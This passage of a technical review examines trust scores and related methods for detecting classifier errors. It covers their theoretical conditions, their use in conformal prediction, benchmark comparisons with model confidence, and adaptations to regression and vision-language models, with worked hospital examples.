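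All three theorems also require $k$, the number of neighbours in the filter, to grow with the number of examples. The experiments fix $k = 10$, so the proof that the error vanishes with more data does not cover them. With $k = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and a million examples, the second term is about 1.2 before multiplying by the constant, and it rises slowly as examples are added.

### Why a user cannot check the conditions

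A hospital applying Theorem 4 to a patient would have to compare the score with a threshold that contains $\gamma$, $\epsilon_n$ and the patient's true distances to the class regions, none of which it knows. The theorem also holds only when $n$ is "sufficiently large", and how large $n$ must be depends on the distribution the examples came from.

The margin assumption is even harder to verify, because it concerns the probabilities of the diagnoses at every possible input. If the hospital knew those probabilities, it could use the Bayes-optimal classifier and wouldn't need a trust score. The hospital could sort past patients by their distance ratios and check whether the closer class was usually the right one. This might show that the assumption is false but couldn't confirm it, because an average over many patients can hide those for whom the assumption fails.

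Some common uses of the score don't meet the conditions of Theorem 4. The theorem requires the filter to drop more than a positive fraction of noise, but the image experiments and the default settings of the released code use no filter. It also assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample from the same distribution as new cases. This may fail when the score uses distances between a network's activations and the labelled examples are the network's own training data, because training has shaped their activations and those of new patients may be distributed differently.

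The theorem shows why a ratio of distances can be informative, but the cutoff a doctor would use still has to come from tests on labelled cases.

### A guarantee that needs fewer conditions

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set of labels it outputs contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, whereas a trust score rates a single answer. The main requirement is that the new case and a set of labelled calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Random draws from the same population meet this condition.

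The common version, split conformal prediction, takes a trained model and a measure of how badly a label fits an input. A simple measure is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. Let $\delta$ be the share of misses to allow. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the measure for the true label of each of $n$ calibration cases.
2. Sort the results and take the one in position $(1-\delta)(n+1)$, rounded up, as the cutoff.
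3. For a new case, include every label whose measure does not exceed the cutoff.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration patients and allows the set to miss the true diagnosis 10% of the time. The cutoff is the 90th smallest value, say 0.75, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.55 for flu, 0.30 for a cold and 0.15 for pneumonia, the set is {flu, cold}. For a patient with a probability of 0.92 for flu, the set is {flu}.

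This works if the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 others. The value for her true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor model still reaches this rate, but its sets are larger.

However, the 90% is an average over patients, like the accuracy of the hospital's model. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that has memorized 90% of the cases and learned nothing useful about the rest. Its sets can contain the true label for every memorized case and miss it for all the others, so the guarantee holds even though the sets fail in the cases where a doctor needs them.

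Ideally, the sets would contain the true label 90% of the time for each kind of patient. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that no method can achieve this exactly without strong assumptions about the data. Researchers therefore aim for even coverage across a coarser description of the cases.

### Using trust scores to even out the coverage

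Kaur and colleagues describe each case by two numbers, the model's confidence and the trust score. They start from the finding that the rate of misses depends on the model's confidence and on how far the model departs from the Bayes-optimal classifier. The worst cases are when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose the patient with 0.92 for flu actually has pneumonia. Her set contains only "flu", and confidence alone gives no reason to enlarge it, but a low trust score might.

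The trust score thus serves as an observable stand-in for disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the role that Theorem 4 suggests for it. Instead of one cutoff for everyone, Kaur and colleagues fit a cutoff that varies with confidence and trust. The fit uses quantile regression, which penalizes a cutoff $g$ for a calibration value $e$ by

$$(1-\delta)\max(e - g, 0) + \delta\max(g - e, 0)$$

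With $\delta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes a value above the cutoff nine times as much as one the same distance below it, so the best cutoff leaves about one value in ten above it. If true diagnoses tend to fit badly for patients whose predictions are confident but have low trust scores, the cutoff rises for those patients and their prediction sets grow.

This use of the score is safer than applying Theorem 4 directly. The coverage guarantee holds even if the margin assumption is false, because the calibration cases set the cutoff. If the trust score were unrelated to the model's errors, the only harm would be that it failed to even out the coverage. That is a possible concern, because Kaur and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the trust score and the rank the classifier gave to the true label.

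They compared their method with standard conformal prediction on several image datasets, including ImageNet. In general, it made coverage more even across classes, arbitrary subgroups and demographic groups. But on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the average set grew from 4.32 labels to 22.36. Braun and colleagues also found that better coverage of individual cases often comes with larger sets. Whether better coverage is worth the larger sets depends on the use. A doctor given a set of 22 possible diagnoses learns that the prediction is uncertain, but can do little else with it.

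The evidence for more even coverage depends partly on how one measures evenness. Kaur and colleagues used the coverage gap, which is the absolute difference between a group's coverage and the target, averaged over groups of test cases. Braun and colleagues tested this measure on artificial data with eight features, only one of which affected how uncertain the outcome was. Standard prediction sets missed the 90% target by 9.8 percentage points on average across inputs, while a second collection met it exactly for every input. With 1,500 test cases, the coverage gap was 0.016 for the standard sets and 0.014 for the others, so it hardly distinguished them.

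Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict whether a set contains the true label. If the classifier does better than always answering "90%", coverage must be uneven. This method estimated the deviation at 9.1 points for the standard sets and near zero for the exact ones. The test means that a small coverage gap is weak evidence of even coverage. It doesn't refute the results of Kaur and colleagues, because it formed its groups by clustering the features and they used different groups.

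The formal guarantee also ensures the right coverage only at each level of confidence and at each level of trust, not for combinations of the two. Kaur and colleagues state it for confidence and trust jointly, but it has this limit because the functions in their corollary add a term for confidence to a separate term for trust. The invented figures below show the difference for four groups of equal size.

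| | Low trust | High trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Low confidence | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Average | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Coverage averages 90% in every row and column, but it is only 80% for confident predictions with low trust scores, the group the method was designed to protect. Kaur and colleagues' experiments used polynomials instead of these sums. Polynomials can let confidence and trust score interact, but they don't guarantee coverage for any particular group either.

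Even a joint guarantee would hold only on average over patients with similar confidence and trust scores, who may differ in every other way. It would also hold only while new patients resemble the calibration patients. Zhou and colleagues add that the method assumes that the original training data is accessible and that the model remains reliable in the population where it is used.

The paper's own method drops both assumptions. It trains a second model on a small set of recently labelled cases to predict where the first model is right, with the trust score as one of several possible inputs. In a test on tumour images, the first model was trained at one hospital and 10% of the later cases came from another. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell well short of that on cases where the first model was unreliable. The new method came closer to the target on those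 cases, with prediction sets of similar size.

The guarantee for the hard cases weakens as the second model makes mistakes. Let $G$ be the group of cases for which the first model's true chance of being right is below some threshold. One version of the method guarantees that coverage within $G$ is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{(1+\delta)\Pr(\text{the second model puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold})}{\Pr(\text{a case belongs to } G)}$$

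Suppose 10% of patients belong to $G$, the target is 90%, and the second model misplaces 2% of all patients. The guaranteed coverage for the hard cases is then $0.9 - 1.1 \times 0.02/0.1$, or 68%. If the model misplaces 5%, the guaranteed coverage is 35%. The actual coverage may be much higher, but the hospital cannot calculate even this lower bound, because it doesn't know which patients truly belong to $G$.

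## How well does the score tell right predictions from wrong ones?

In the 2018 experiments, the trust score detected errors better than the classifier's own confidence did on small tables of measurements, but hardly better on images. More recent tests of similar signals suggest that a well-trained network's confidence is often hard to improve on when new data resemble the training data.

### The 2018 experiments

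Jiang and colleagues began with five datasets from the public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). For each dataset they used three kinds of classifier: a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability). They repeatedly split the data at random into two halves with the same mix of classes, used one half as the labelled examples for the trust score, and evaluated the scores on the other.

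The evaluation measured precision at each percentile of the score. For trustworthy predictions, precision was the classifier's accuracy on the predictions at or above a given percentile. Suppose a hospital ranks 1,000 diagnoses by score and keeps the 200 above the 80th percentile. If 196 of them are right, the precision is 98%. For suspicious predictions, precision was the error rate among the predictions with the lowest scores. If 60 of the 200 lowest-scoring diagnoses are wrong, the precision is 30%.

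This test compared the trust score with the classifier's confidence and with the ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest classes, which does not use the classifier's prediction. Averaged over the splits, the trust score had consistently higher precision than both across the datasets and classifiers.

When the classifier predicts the closest class, the trust score is the reciprocal of the plain ratio, so the two rank such cases identically. The trust score's advantage over the plain ratio therefore comes entirely from cases where the classifier predicts another class, and so disagrees with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

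The results for images were much weaker. The trust score gave little or no improvement over confidence on the four datasets tested, and Jiang and colleagues call the outcome on CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". The networks had accuracies of 99.07% on MNIST, 95.45% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 93.56% on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and 70.48% on CIFAR-100.

The first version of the paper, from May 2018, made stronger claims. It reported that the score also outperformed the competing methods on MNIST and on 20 classes of ImageNet, after PCA had reduced each image to 20 numbers. Its abstract called the score "a considerably more effective alternative" to confidence, while the final abstract says only that it is more effective in many situations. The version therefore matters when citing the paper as evidence that trust scores work on images.

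### Why the gain shrinks as models improve

Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score's gain over confidence shrank as the classifier became more accurate. In the first version of their paper, they trained the same network on MNIST with different batch sizes and learning rates, and the trust score's lead over the other methods was largest for the less accurate networks.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. They assume a two-class task in which a nearest-neighbour classifier that is right 90% of the time is used to check a model, and every case where the two disagree is flagged. They also assume that the errors of the classifier and the model are independent.

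| Model's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Disagreements where the model is wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| 95% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 99% | 108 | 9 | 8% |

With two classes, exactly one of the classifiers is right whenever they disagree. If the model has accuracy $p$ and the checker has accuracy $q$, the share of disagreements where the model is wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{(1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q)}$$

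As the model improves, it makes fewer errors for the checker to catch, but the checker still flags some correct predictions by mistake. When the model is 99% accurate, a doctor who rechecked all 108 flagged diagnoses would find that 99 of them were right.

The share exceeds one half only if the checker is more accurate than the model. In the first row, the hospital could raise its accuracy from 80% to 90% by replacing the model with the nearest-neighbour classifier. A large benefit from the trust score may therefore mean only that the model was a poor choice for the task. A reviewer of the paper by Jiang and colleagues asked how the score's performance related to the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier behind it. The answer matters because a score that helps only when the model is worse than nearest neighbours has few uses.

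The checker ranks cases equally well in all three rows, flagging 90% of the model's errors and 10% of its right answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Its precision falls because there are fewer errors to find, as it would for any other method. A confidence threshold that flags 70% of the errors and 30% of the right answers would have a precision of 37%, 11% and 2% in the three rows. The checker's lead would therefore shrink from 32 percentage points to 21 and then 6, although neither method had changed. The same effect may explain some of the shrinking gain in the 2018 curves.

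In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The model and the checker often learn from the same records, and an unusual case of pneumonia can mislead both. Suppose the model is 95% accurate and the checker is also wrong in 40 of the model's 50 errors. The two now disagree in 70 of every 1,000 cases, and the model is wrong in only 10 of those, or 14%. The checker misses the other 40 errors because it gives the same wrong answer as the model, so a trust score above 1 would be falsely reassuring for these patients.

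Shared errors have a different effect when the model is the weaker of the two. With $D$ as the fraction of cases where they disagree, the share where the model is wrong is always

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q - p}{2D}$$

whether or not the errors are independent. Shared errors make $D$ smaller, which moves the share further from one half. For a model with 80% accuracy, sharing 80 of the checker's 100 errors raises the share from 69% to 86%. However, the checker then catches only 120 of the model's 200 errors instead of 180.

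This calculation treats the trust score as a yes-or-no flag. The real score also depends on how much closer one class is than another, so it can rank cases on which the two classifiers agree. It can therefore do better than the flag, or worse if the sizes of the ratios are misleading.

The arithmetic does not explain the result on CIFAR-100, where a network with 70.48% accuracy makes 2,952 errors in 10,000 images, so there should be plenty to find. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues measured distances in the last layers of the network itself, where images that confuse the network may also lie near examples of the wrong class. Another is that, with 99 other classes, the closest may be nearby by chance, which would push most scores towards 1. Their experiments do not separate these explanations.

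### What the 2018 comparison left out

Jiang and colleagues did not compare the trust score with calibrated confidence. They reasoned that calibration typically leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged, "at least in the binary case", and their curves depend only on that order. But the image datasets have ten or 100 classes, and calibration can change the order when there are more than two.

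The table shows an invented example for temperature scaling, with $T$ as the divisor of the logits.

| | Logits for flu, cold, pneumonia | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Patient 2 | 1.8, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The model predicts flu for both patients. Patient 1 has one close alternative, while patient 2 has two that are further behind. A higher softmax temperature spreads the probability more evenly, and patient 2's confidence falls more because both alternatives gain. With two classes, changing the temperature cannot reverse the order of the patients' confidence, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps the gaps in order.

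Omitting a calibrated baseline probably made little difference. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, tested the highest class probability with and without a temperature tuned on labelled images. For two networks on CIFAR-10, tuning raised the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.913 and from 0.924 to 0.926. On ImageNet, it stayed at 0.864. The largest gain is close to the variation between their repeated runs. Calibrating the baseline might have narrowed the trust score's lead slightly on some datasets, but it would probably not have reversed a large lead.

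The choice of baselines raises a bigger doubt. The trust score uses labelled examples to check a finished classifier, but the confidence baseline makes no further use of them. A fairer baseline would use the same examples to learn where the classifier fails. The first version of the paper included four neural networks trained to predict the classifier's errors, some with its confidence as an input, but the final comparison keeps only confidence and the plain distance ratio. It therefore shows that nearby labels can add information to confidence, but not that a ratio of distances is the best way to use them.

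The reviewer also noted that the percentiles seemed to come from the test cases. This is fair for comparing rankings, because it treats every method the same way, but it doesn't show how well a threshold set in advance would work. A hospital, for example, would have to decide whether a patient's score is in the lowest 5% without waiting for the scores of the next 1,000 patients.

### Later comparisons of distance with confidence

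A recent experiment on CIFAR-10 did set its thresholds in advance, and its distance signal performed poorly. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network that classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly, leaving 708 errors. The distance signal measured how far an image's activations in the next-to-last layer were from the predicted class's centroid, the average activations of its correctly classified examples. Gogulapati compared this signal with confidence and with entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, then combined the signals by logistic regression.

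| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Distance to centroid | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

Distance had an AUROC of 0.822, far above chance, but adding it to the other two signals made the ranking worse, especially among the predictions an operator would trust most. This is surprising because the regression could have given distance a weight of zero.

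Gogulapati suggested a reason but did not test it. The regression is fitted to estimate error probabilities accurately, which is different from ranking cases correctly. Most images have a confidence close to 1, but the tiny differences in confidence still help show which predictions are wrong. A noisy distance signal can obscure those differences while barely affecting how well the probabilities fit.

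The weaker ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would keep errors among the accepted images below 5%, allowing for chance in the calibration data. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, the confidence threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images and the distance threshold accepted 62.0%. With 250 calibration images, the confidence threshold still accepted 70.8%, but no distance threshold met the requirement. A poor score would therefore be a greater problem for a hospital with few confirmed diagnoses to use for calibration.

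Unlike the trust score, the distance to a centroid ignores the other classes. If most images are within 2 units of their predicted class, a centroid method would flag an image that is 4 units away, even if the nearest other class is 12 units away and the distance ratio is therefore 3, well above 1. The same method would accept an image 2 units from its predicted class, even if another class is only 1.5 units away and the ratio is 0.75. Gogulapati recommends testing stronger signals, including the trust score, in the same way. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one training run of one network, so it is weak evidence against distance-based scores in general.

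Yan and Weng obtained better results with a different kind of distance. Their robust radius is the smallest change to an input that alters the model's prediction:

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_\infty : \hat{y}(x + \delta) \ne \hat{y}(x)\}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The radius is the distance to the model's decision boundary, not to labelled examples. The idea is that wrong predictions tend to lie close to the boundary. Calculating the radius exactly is infeasible for large networks, so one of their methods finds the direction in which the prediction weakens fastest and searches along it for the point where the predicted class changes.

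They also developed a training method, called RAT, that pushes correctly classified training examples away from the boundary and lets misclassified ones stay near it. The table gives the AUROC for each combination to separate the effect of the radius from the effect of the training. The CIFAR-10 figures are for one of their two networks.

| | Confidence | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.898 | 0.926 |
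| CIFAR-10, RAT | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| ImageNet, RAT | 0.868 | 0.847 |

On CIFAR-10, with either kind of training, the radius did better than confidence, but changing the training helped more than changing the score. On ImageNet, the radius did worse than confidence, even falling below the 0.864 that confidence reached with ordinary training. Yan and Weng write that their method consistently outperforms other confidence scores on every dataset, but on ImageNet this is true only if RAT training with ordinary confidence as the score counts as their method.

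Computing the radius also requires the model's gradients, which the vendor of a black box may not supply. A hospital that has only the predicted diagnoses could compute a trust score, but not this radius with Yan and Weng's methods. Yan and Weng did not use the trust score as a baseline, so their results do not show which of the two distances is better.

### When a second signal adds information

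A score can rank errors less well than confidence and still be useful, if it finds errors that confidence misses. It adds nothing if, once the confidence is known, the score says nothing more about whether the prediction is right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence}, \text{score}) = \Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence})$$

Suppose a hospital looks only at diagnoses where the model's confidence is near 0.9. If the model is right for 90% of them whether the trust score is high or low, the trust score adds no information at that confidence level. If the model is right for 97% of those with high trust scores and 70% of those with low ones, the doctor has a reason to look at both numbers. Separate curves for confidence and the trust score, such as those in the 2018 paper, cannot distinguish between these two cases.

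Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, test a different signal. They apply six mild changes to an image, such as a small rotation or blur, and record how often the predicted class stays the same and how much the confidence changes. Across 201 evaluations, the resulting consistency score was worse than confidence at detecting errors on unaltered data in every family of models. For one group of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

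They explain the redundancy with a short proof. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits when the image changes. The prediction can switch to another class only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

Predictions that switch easily usually had a small gap to begin with. The original output already contains that gap, so the consistency score can add information only through the size of the change. Among images with similar gaps, that size predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

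The trust score could pass this test where consistency fails, because it uses labelled examples that are not part of the model's output. But distances in the model's own layers are a less independent check than distances between raw measurements.

Distances computed from the output probabilities are the least independent. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) measures how far a network's probabilities are from the average probabilities of correct predictions in each class, and withholds an answer when the distance exceeds a threshold. With two classes, a prediction with confidence $p$ is $\sqrt{2}\,|p - m|$ away from a class average of $m$. When $p$ is below $m$, a larger distance means lower confidence. The paper describes the distance as a proxy for confidence. The distance can be a convenient rule for abstention, but it contains no information beyond the probabilities and the averages.

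Kaur and colleagues' work on prediction sets, described earlier, is the closest recent test of using the trust score alongside the model's confidence. Their results are consistent with the score adding a little information, but they do not measure how many more errors it would help a doctor catch.

### When the data change

Confidence is most likely to mislead on inputs unlike the training data, so a second signal could help most there. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty about a prediction. The new data may differ from the training data, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. The classes may overlap, as when flu and a cold produce the same symptoms, or the model may have learned the task badly. They write that the trust score accounts for the first source but does not explicitly account for the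 other two.

This is a judgement about how the method works, and the formula only partly supports it. The score responds to overlapping classes, since ambiguous cases get scores near 1. It also responds to a badly trained model when that model disagrees with nearby labelled examples, and the 2018 gains were largest for less accurate classifiers. But novel cases can also get scores near 1, as the earlier example of a distant point showed.

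Rajendran and LeVine propose a score, ALICE, that keeps these sources apart. If the only concern is whether the predicted class is right, it reduces to

$$\text{ALICE}(x) = \Pr(x \text{ is familiar}) \times \Pr(\text{predicted class} \mid x \text{ is familiar})$$

The first factor compares the input's distance from the centre of each class with the distances of training examples, allowing for the spread of the class in each direction. The second comes from a simple classifier fitted to the network's activations. Suppose an ambiguous patient has factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and a patient with an unknown disease has factors of 0.02 and 0.95. Multiplying the factors gives scores of 0.45 and 0.019, whereas the trust score could be close to 1 for both patients.

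Rajendran and LeVine report that ALICE significantly outperforms the trust score on Digits (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their test favors ALICE somewhat, because it averages results over 100 levels of error tolerance, which ALICE takes as an input and the trust score cannot use. A hospital that cares only whether a diagnosis is right or wrong would need a comparison at the one tolerance level that fits this case.

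A change in the data can also invalidate a threshold even if the scores keep the same order. Suppose an X-ray is 1 unit from the predicted class and 3 from the nearest other class, so the score is 3. A new scanner then shifts every image by 5 units in a direction unrelated to the disease. The distances become $\sqrt{1 + 25} \approx 5.10$ and $\sqrt{9 + 25} \approx 5.83$, and the score falls to 1.14. If the model had predicted the other class, the score would have risen from 0.33 to 0.87. The first prediction still scores higher, but a hospital that refers every patient with a score below 2 would now refer the patient in either case. The drop in the high scores would alert an operator to the new scanner, but it wouldn't show whether the diagnoses had become less accurate.

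Later experiments also show that extra signals can be more useful after the data change, although they test signals other than the trust score. Yan and Weng tuned the methods on clean images only, and found that the robust radius outperformed its baselines on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise and blur. Kalita and Singh found that consistency was redundant on clean images but added information when the images were corrupted with noise. The benefit was larger where the network was more overconfident.

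That benefit did not extend to kinds of change that Kalita and Singh had not used to fit their method. This seriously limits the method's use in hospitals, which rarely know in advance how their data will change. A check that works for grainy X-rays may not help with X-rays from a different population. Gogulapati's experiment with *ShiftGuard* included no changed data, so the failure of distance there does not show whether distance is useful after a change.

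In an adversarial attack, someone makes small changes to an input to cause a wrong prediction. Kalita and Singh used consistency to separate attacked images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means that the network was usually more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by looking for stable errors, but then changed the prediction much less often.

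Kalita and Singh found that models trained on retinal scans made many wrong predictions that were stable under small alterations. This was partly because the training and test scans contained the classes in different proportions. Correcting for this difference closed about 40% of the gap between the models' consistency and their accuracy.

Such a change does not affect the trust score of an individual case if the labelled examples are fixed. In the earlier example of a blood marker, a patient with a value of 2.5 was about five times as likely to have flu as the rare disease, because flu was 100 times as common. If an outbreak makes flu only ten times as common, the same patient is about twice as likely to have the rare disease. The trust score for "flu" stays close to 0, because the patient's distances to the stored examples have not changed.

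## How has the idea been adapted to other kinds of model?

The 2018 trust score needs a predicted class, labelled examples of every class and a meaningful distance between inputs. For many models, at least one of these is unavailable. A model that forecasts how many days a patient will stay in hospital has no classes, and users of a commercial language model have neither a fixed list of answers nor access to its training data. Researchers have found substitutes for the missing parts and have also tried to improve the score for ordinary classifiers.

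### Learning how to weigh the neighbours

The trust score uses one example per class and ignores the classifier's confidence. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed ratio with a small neural network, NeighborAgg, that learns how to combine evidence from examples with the classifier's confidence.

NeighborAgg keeps the classes but uses several neighbours from each. It finds the $K$ closest training examples in every class and turns each distance $d$ into a similarity $e^{-d}$, which is 1 for an identical input, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3. Xiong and colleagues suggest $K = 5$ for tables of measurements and $K = 10$ for images. With three possible diagnoses and $K = 5$, a patient has a list $h$ of 15 similarities and a list $p$ of three probabilities from the classifier. The network computes

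$$t = \text{softmax}\big(W^\top \sigma([W_h h \,\|\, W_p p])\big)$$

Here $\|$ joins two lists, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W$, $W_h$ and $W_p$ hold the learned weights. The list $t$ has one number per diagnosis, and the score is the number for the predicted diagnosis.

The method learns its weights from labelled cases outside the stored set, because a stored case would be its own closest neighbour. Three diagnoses require only 72 weights, but with 1,000 classes and $K = 10$, $W_h$ alone has 10 million, so the method needs far more labelled data when there are many classes.

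The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors on some of the datasets.

| Dataset and classifier | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed letters, logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Printed letters, neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Credit-card default, neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |
| MNIST | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

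The trust score was much better than confidence in some rows and much worse in others, but NeighborAgg at least matched the better of the two in every row. On images, NeighborAgg barely improved on the trust score, and its lead on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between runs. The trust score clearly beat confidence on MNIST, in contrast to the 2018 result. The reason may be weaker classifiers, since Xiong and colleagues used some shallow networks for images.

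Their experiments also include a baseline that the 2018 comparison lacked, a version of the network trained on the same labelled cases but given only the classifier's probabilities. The full network beat this baseline on all seven tabular datasets tested. This is good evidence that, at least for tables of measurements, neighbours contain information about errors that the classifier's output does not.

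NeighborAgg is less suited to novel cases. If a patient is far from every stored example, all 15 similarities are close to 0 and the score depends only on the classifier's probabilities. Classifiers can be very confident about such inputs, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found with images of random noise.

Xiong and colleagues also used the scores to look for wrong labels, which the filter in the 2018 method can miss. They applied the method to 1.3 million questions from the website Quora that people had labelled as sincere or insincere. From a sample of 500, they estimated that 3% of the labels were wrong. Their procedure guarantees a limit on the share of correct labels it flags, which they set at 5%. That limit still allows it to flag about 63,000 correct labels, more than the estimated 39,000 wrong ones.

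### Scoring a predicted number

In *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021) adapted the trust score to regression models, which predict a number, such as a store's sales or a patient's length of stay. Their method, RETRO-VIZ, uses similar past cases as the neighbours and the known outcomes of those cases in place of class labels. It computes a score and draws a plot that shows why the score is low.

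The score is computed as follows:

1. Remove the tenth of the training examples on which the model's errors are largest. Unlike the 2018 filter, this step depends on the model.
2. If there are more than 15 features, train a separate neural network to reduce them to 10 numbers.
3. Find the $K$ closest remaining examples and calculate $d_1$, their average distance from the new case.
4. Calculate $d_2$, the gap between the model's prediction and the average outcome of those examples.
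5. Combine the two as $R = -(\beta d_1 + (1-\beta) d_2)$, with $\beta = 0.5$ by default.

The best possible score is 0. Two predictions can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose the model predicts a stay of 9 days for a patient whose neighbours are 0.4 away on average and stayed 4 days. Then $d_2$ is 5 and the score is −2.7. Now suppose the model predicts 4.4 days for a patient whose neighbours are 5 away and also stayed 4 days. Then $d_2$ is 0.4 and the score is again −2.7. The first score is low because the prediction contradicts the stays of similar patients, and the second because no one in the records is similar to the patient.

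The plot lets a doctor tell these situations apart. It has a vertical axis for each feature and one for the outcome, and shows the new case and its neighbours as lines across the axes. In one of de Bie and colleagues' examples, the model forecast sales for a store that was much larger than its neighbours and spent more on advertising. The forecast scored 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert who saw the plot could guess that real sales would be higher than the forecast.

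Adding $d_1$ to $d_2$ makes the score depend on the units of measurement. If the hospital records stays in hours, the two patients' scores become −60.2 and −7.3, although nothing about the patients has changed. The optional rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 comes after the addition, so it does not correct the relative weight of the two distances.

de Bie and colleagues tested the score on 13 datasets with nine models each, 117 combinations in all. Some models faced data unlike their training data, some had fitted random quirks in that data, and others were too simple for the task. In every combination, lower scores went with larger errors. The average correlation was −0.56, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none.

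The correlation varied widely around this average. For random forests it was only −0.39. Models built from decision trees can only predict values based on the training outcomes, so $d_2$ stays small even when their predictions are wrong. For a linear regression on sales data supplied by a retailer, the correlation was −0.06, which makes the score almost useless there. The experiments did not compare the score with any other measure of uncertainty, so they do not show whether a simpler one would have done as well.

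A study tested the plot with 41 of the retailer's data scientists and analysts. When shown two plots without their scores, 93% to 98% of participants picked the more trustworthy prediction. When asked to explain why a prediction was or was not trustworthy, 68% to 83% gave the expected reason. However, a choice counted as correct if the prediction had the better RETRO score, not if it had the smaller error. The study therefore shows that trained analysts can read the plot, but not that it helps them catch mistakes. Most participants (63%) agreed that the plot showed how accurate the prediction was, but a comparison with past cases cannot establish that.

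### Checking an image against labelled images

A vision-language model such as CLIP matches images with text. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to turn both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the text describes the image. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text whose embedding is closest to the image's. It needs no labelled images of the classes, so there are no stored neighbours to check its predictions against.

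Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, supply some. Their method, TrustVLM, takes 16 labelled images of each class and averages their embeddings into a prototype, which replaces the individual neighbours. Cosine similarity replaces distance. It depends on the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The score adds the similarity between the image and the prototype of the predicted class to CLIP's own confidence:

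$$\kappa(x) = \max_y p(y \mid x) + \cos(E_x, P_{\hat{y}})$$

$E_x$ is the image's embedding and $P_{\hat{y}}$ is the prototype. Suppose CLIP labels a picture of a dog "seaplane" with a confidence of 0.95, and the picture's similarity to the seaplane prototype is 0.30. The score is 1.25. A correct prediction with a confidence of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 1.50 and ranks higher, although CLIP's confidence in it was lower.

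Across ten datasets of flowers, aircraft, textures and other specialized subjects, the average AUROC rose from 0.822 for confidence alone to 0.870. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the share of wrong predictions that are also accepted fell from 70% to 54%. The gain in AUROC was large for flowers (0.859 to 0.951) and close to zero for cars. On ImageNet and four variants of it, the average rose only from 0.811 to 0.832.

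Gogulapati's distance to a class average, described earlier, made the ranking worse when he combined it with confidence. A similar signal helped in TrustVLM, although alone it was also worse than confidence, with an AUROC of 0.772. It probably helped partly because the best version computes the similarities with DINOv2, a separate image network that may make different mistakes. With CLIP's own image encoder, the AUROC was 0.847, so about half of the gain came from using another network.

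The labelled images account for some of the advantage too. Most of the rival scores in the comparison used none, and the comparison did not include the 2018 trust score. Dong and colleagues also used the prototypes to correct CLIP's predictions, which raised its average accuracy from 63.6% to 76.3%. The AUROC fell to 0.843, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to distinguish from difficult cases that the model got right. Anyone with 16 labelled images per class should probably use them to improve the predictions before using them to rate the predictions.

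### Scoring a language model's answers

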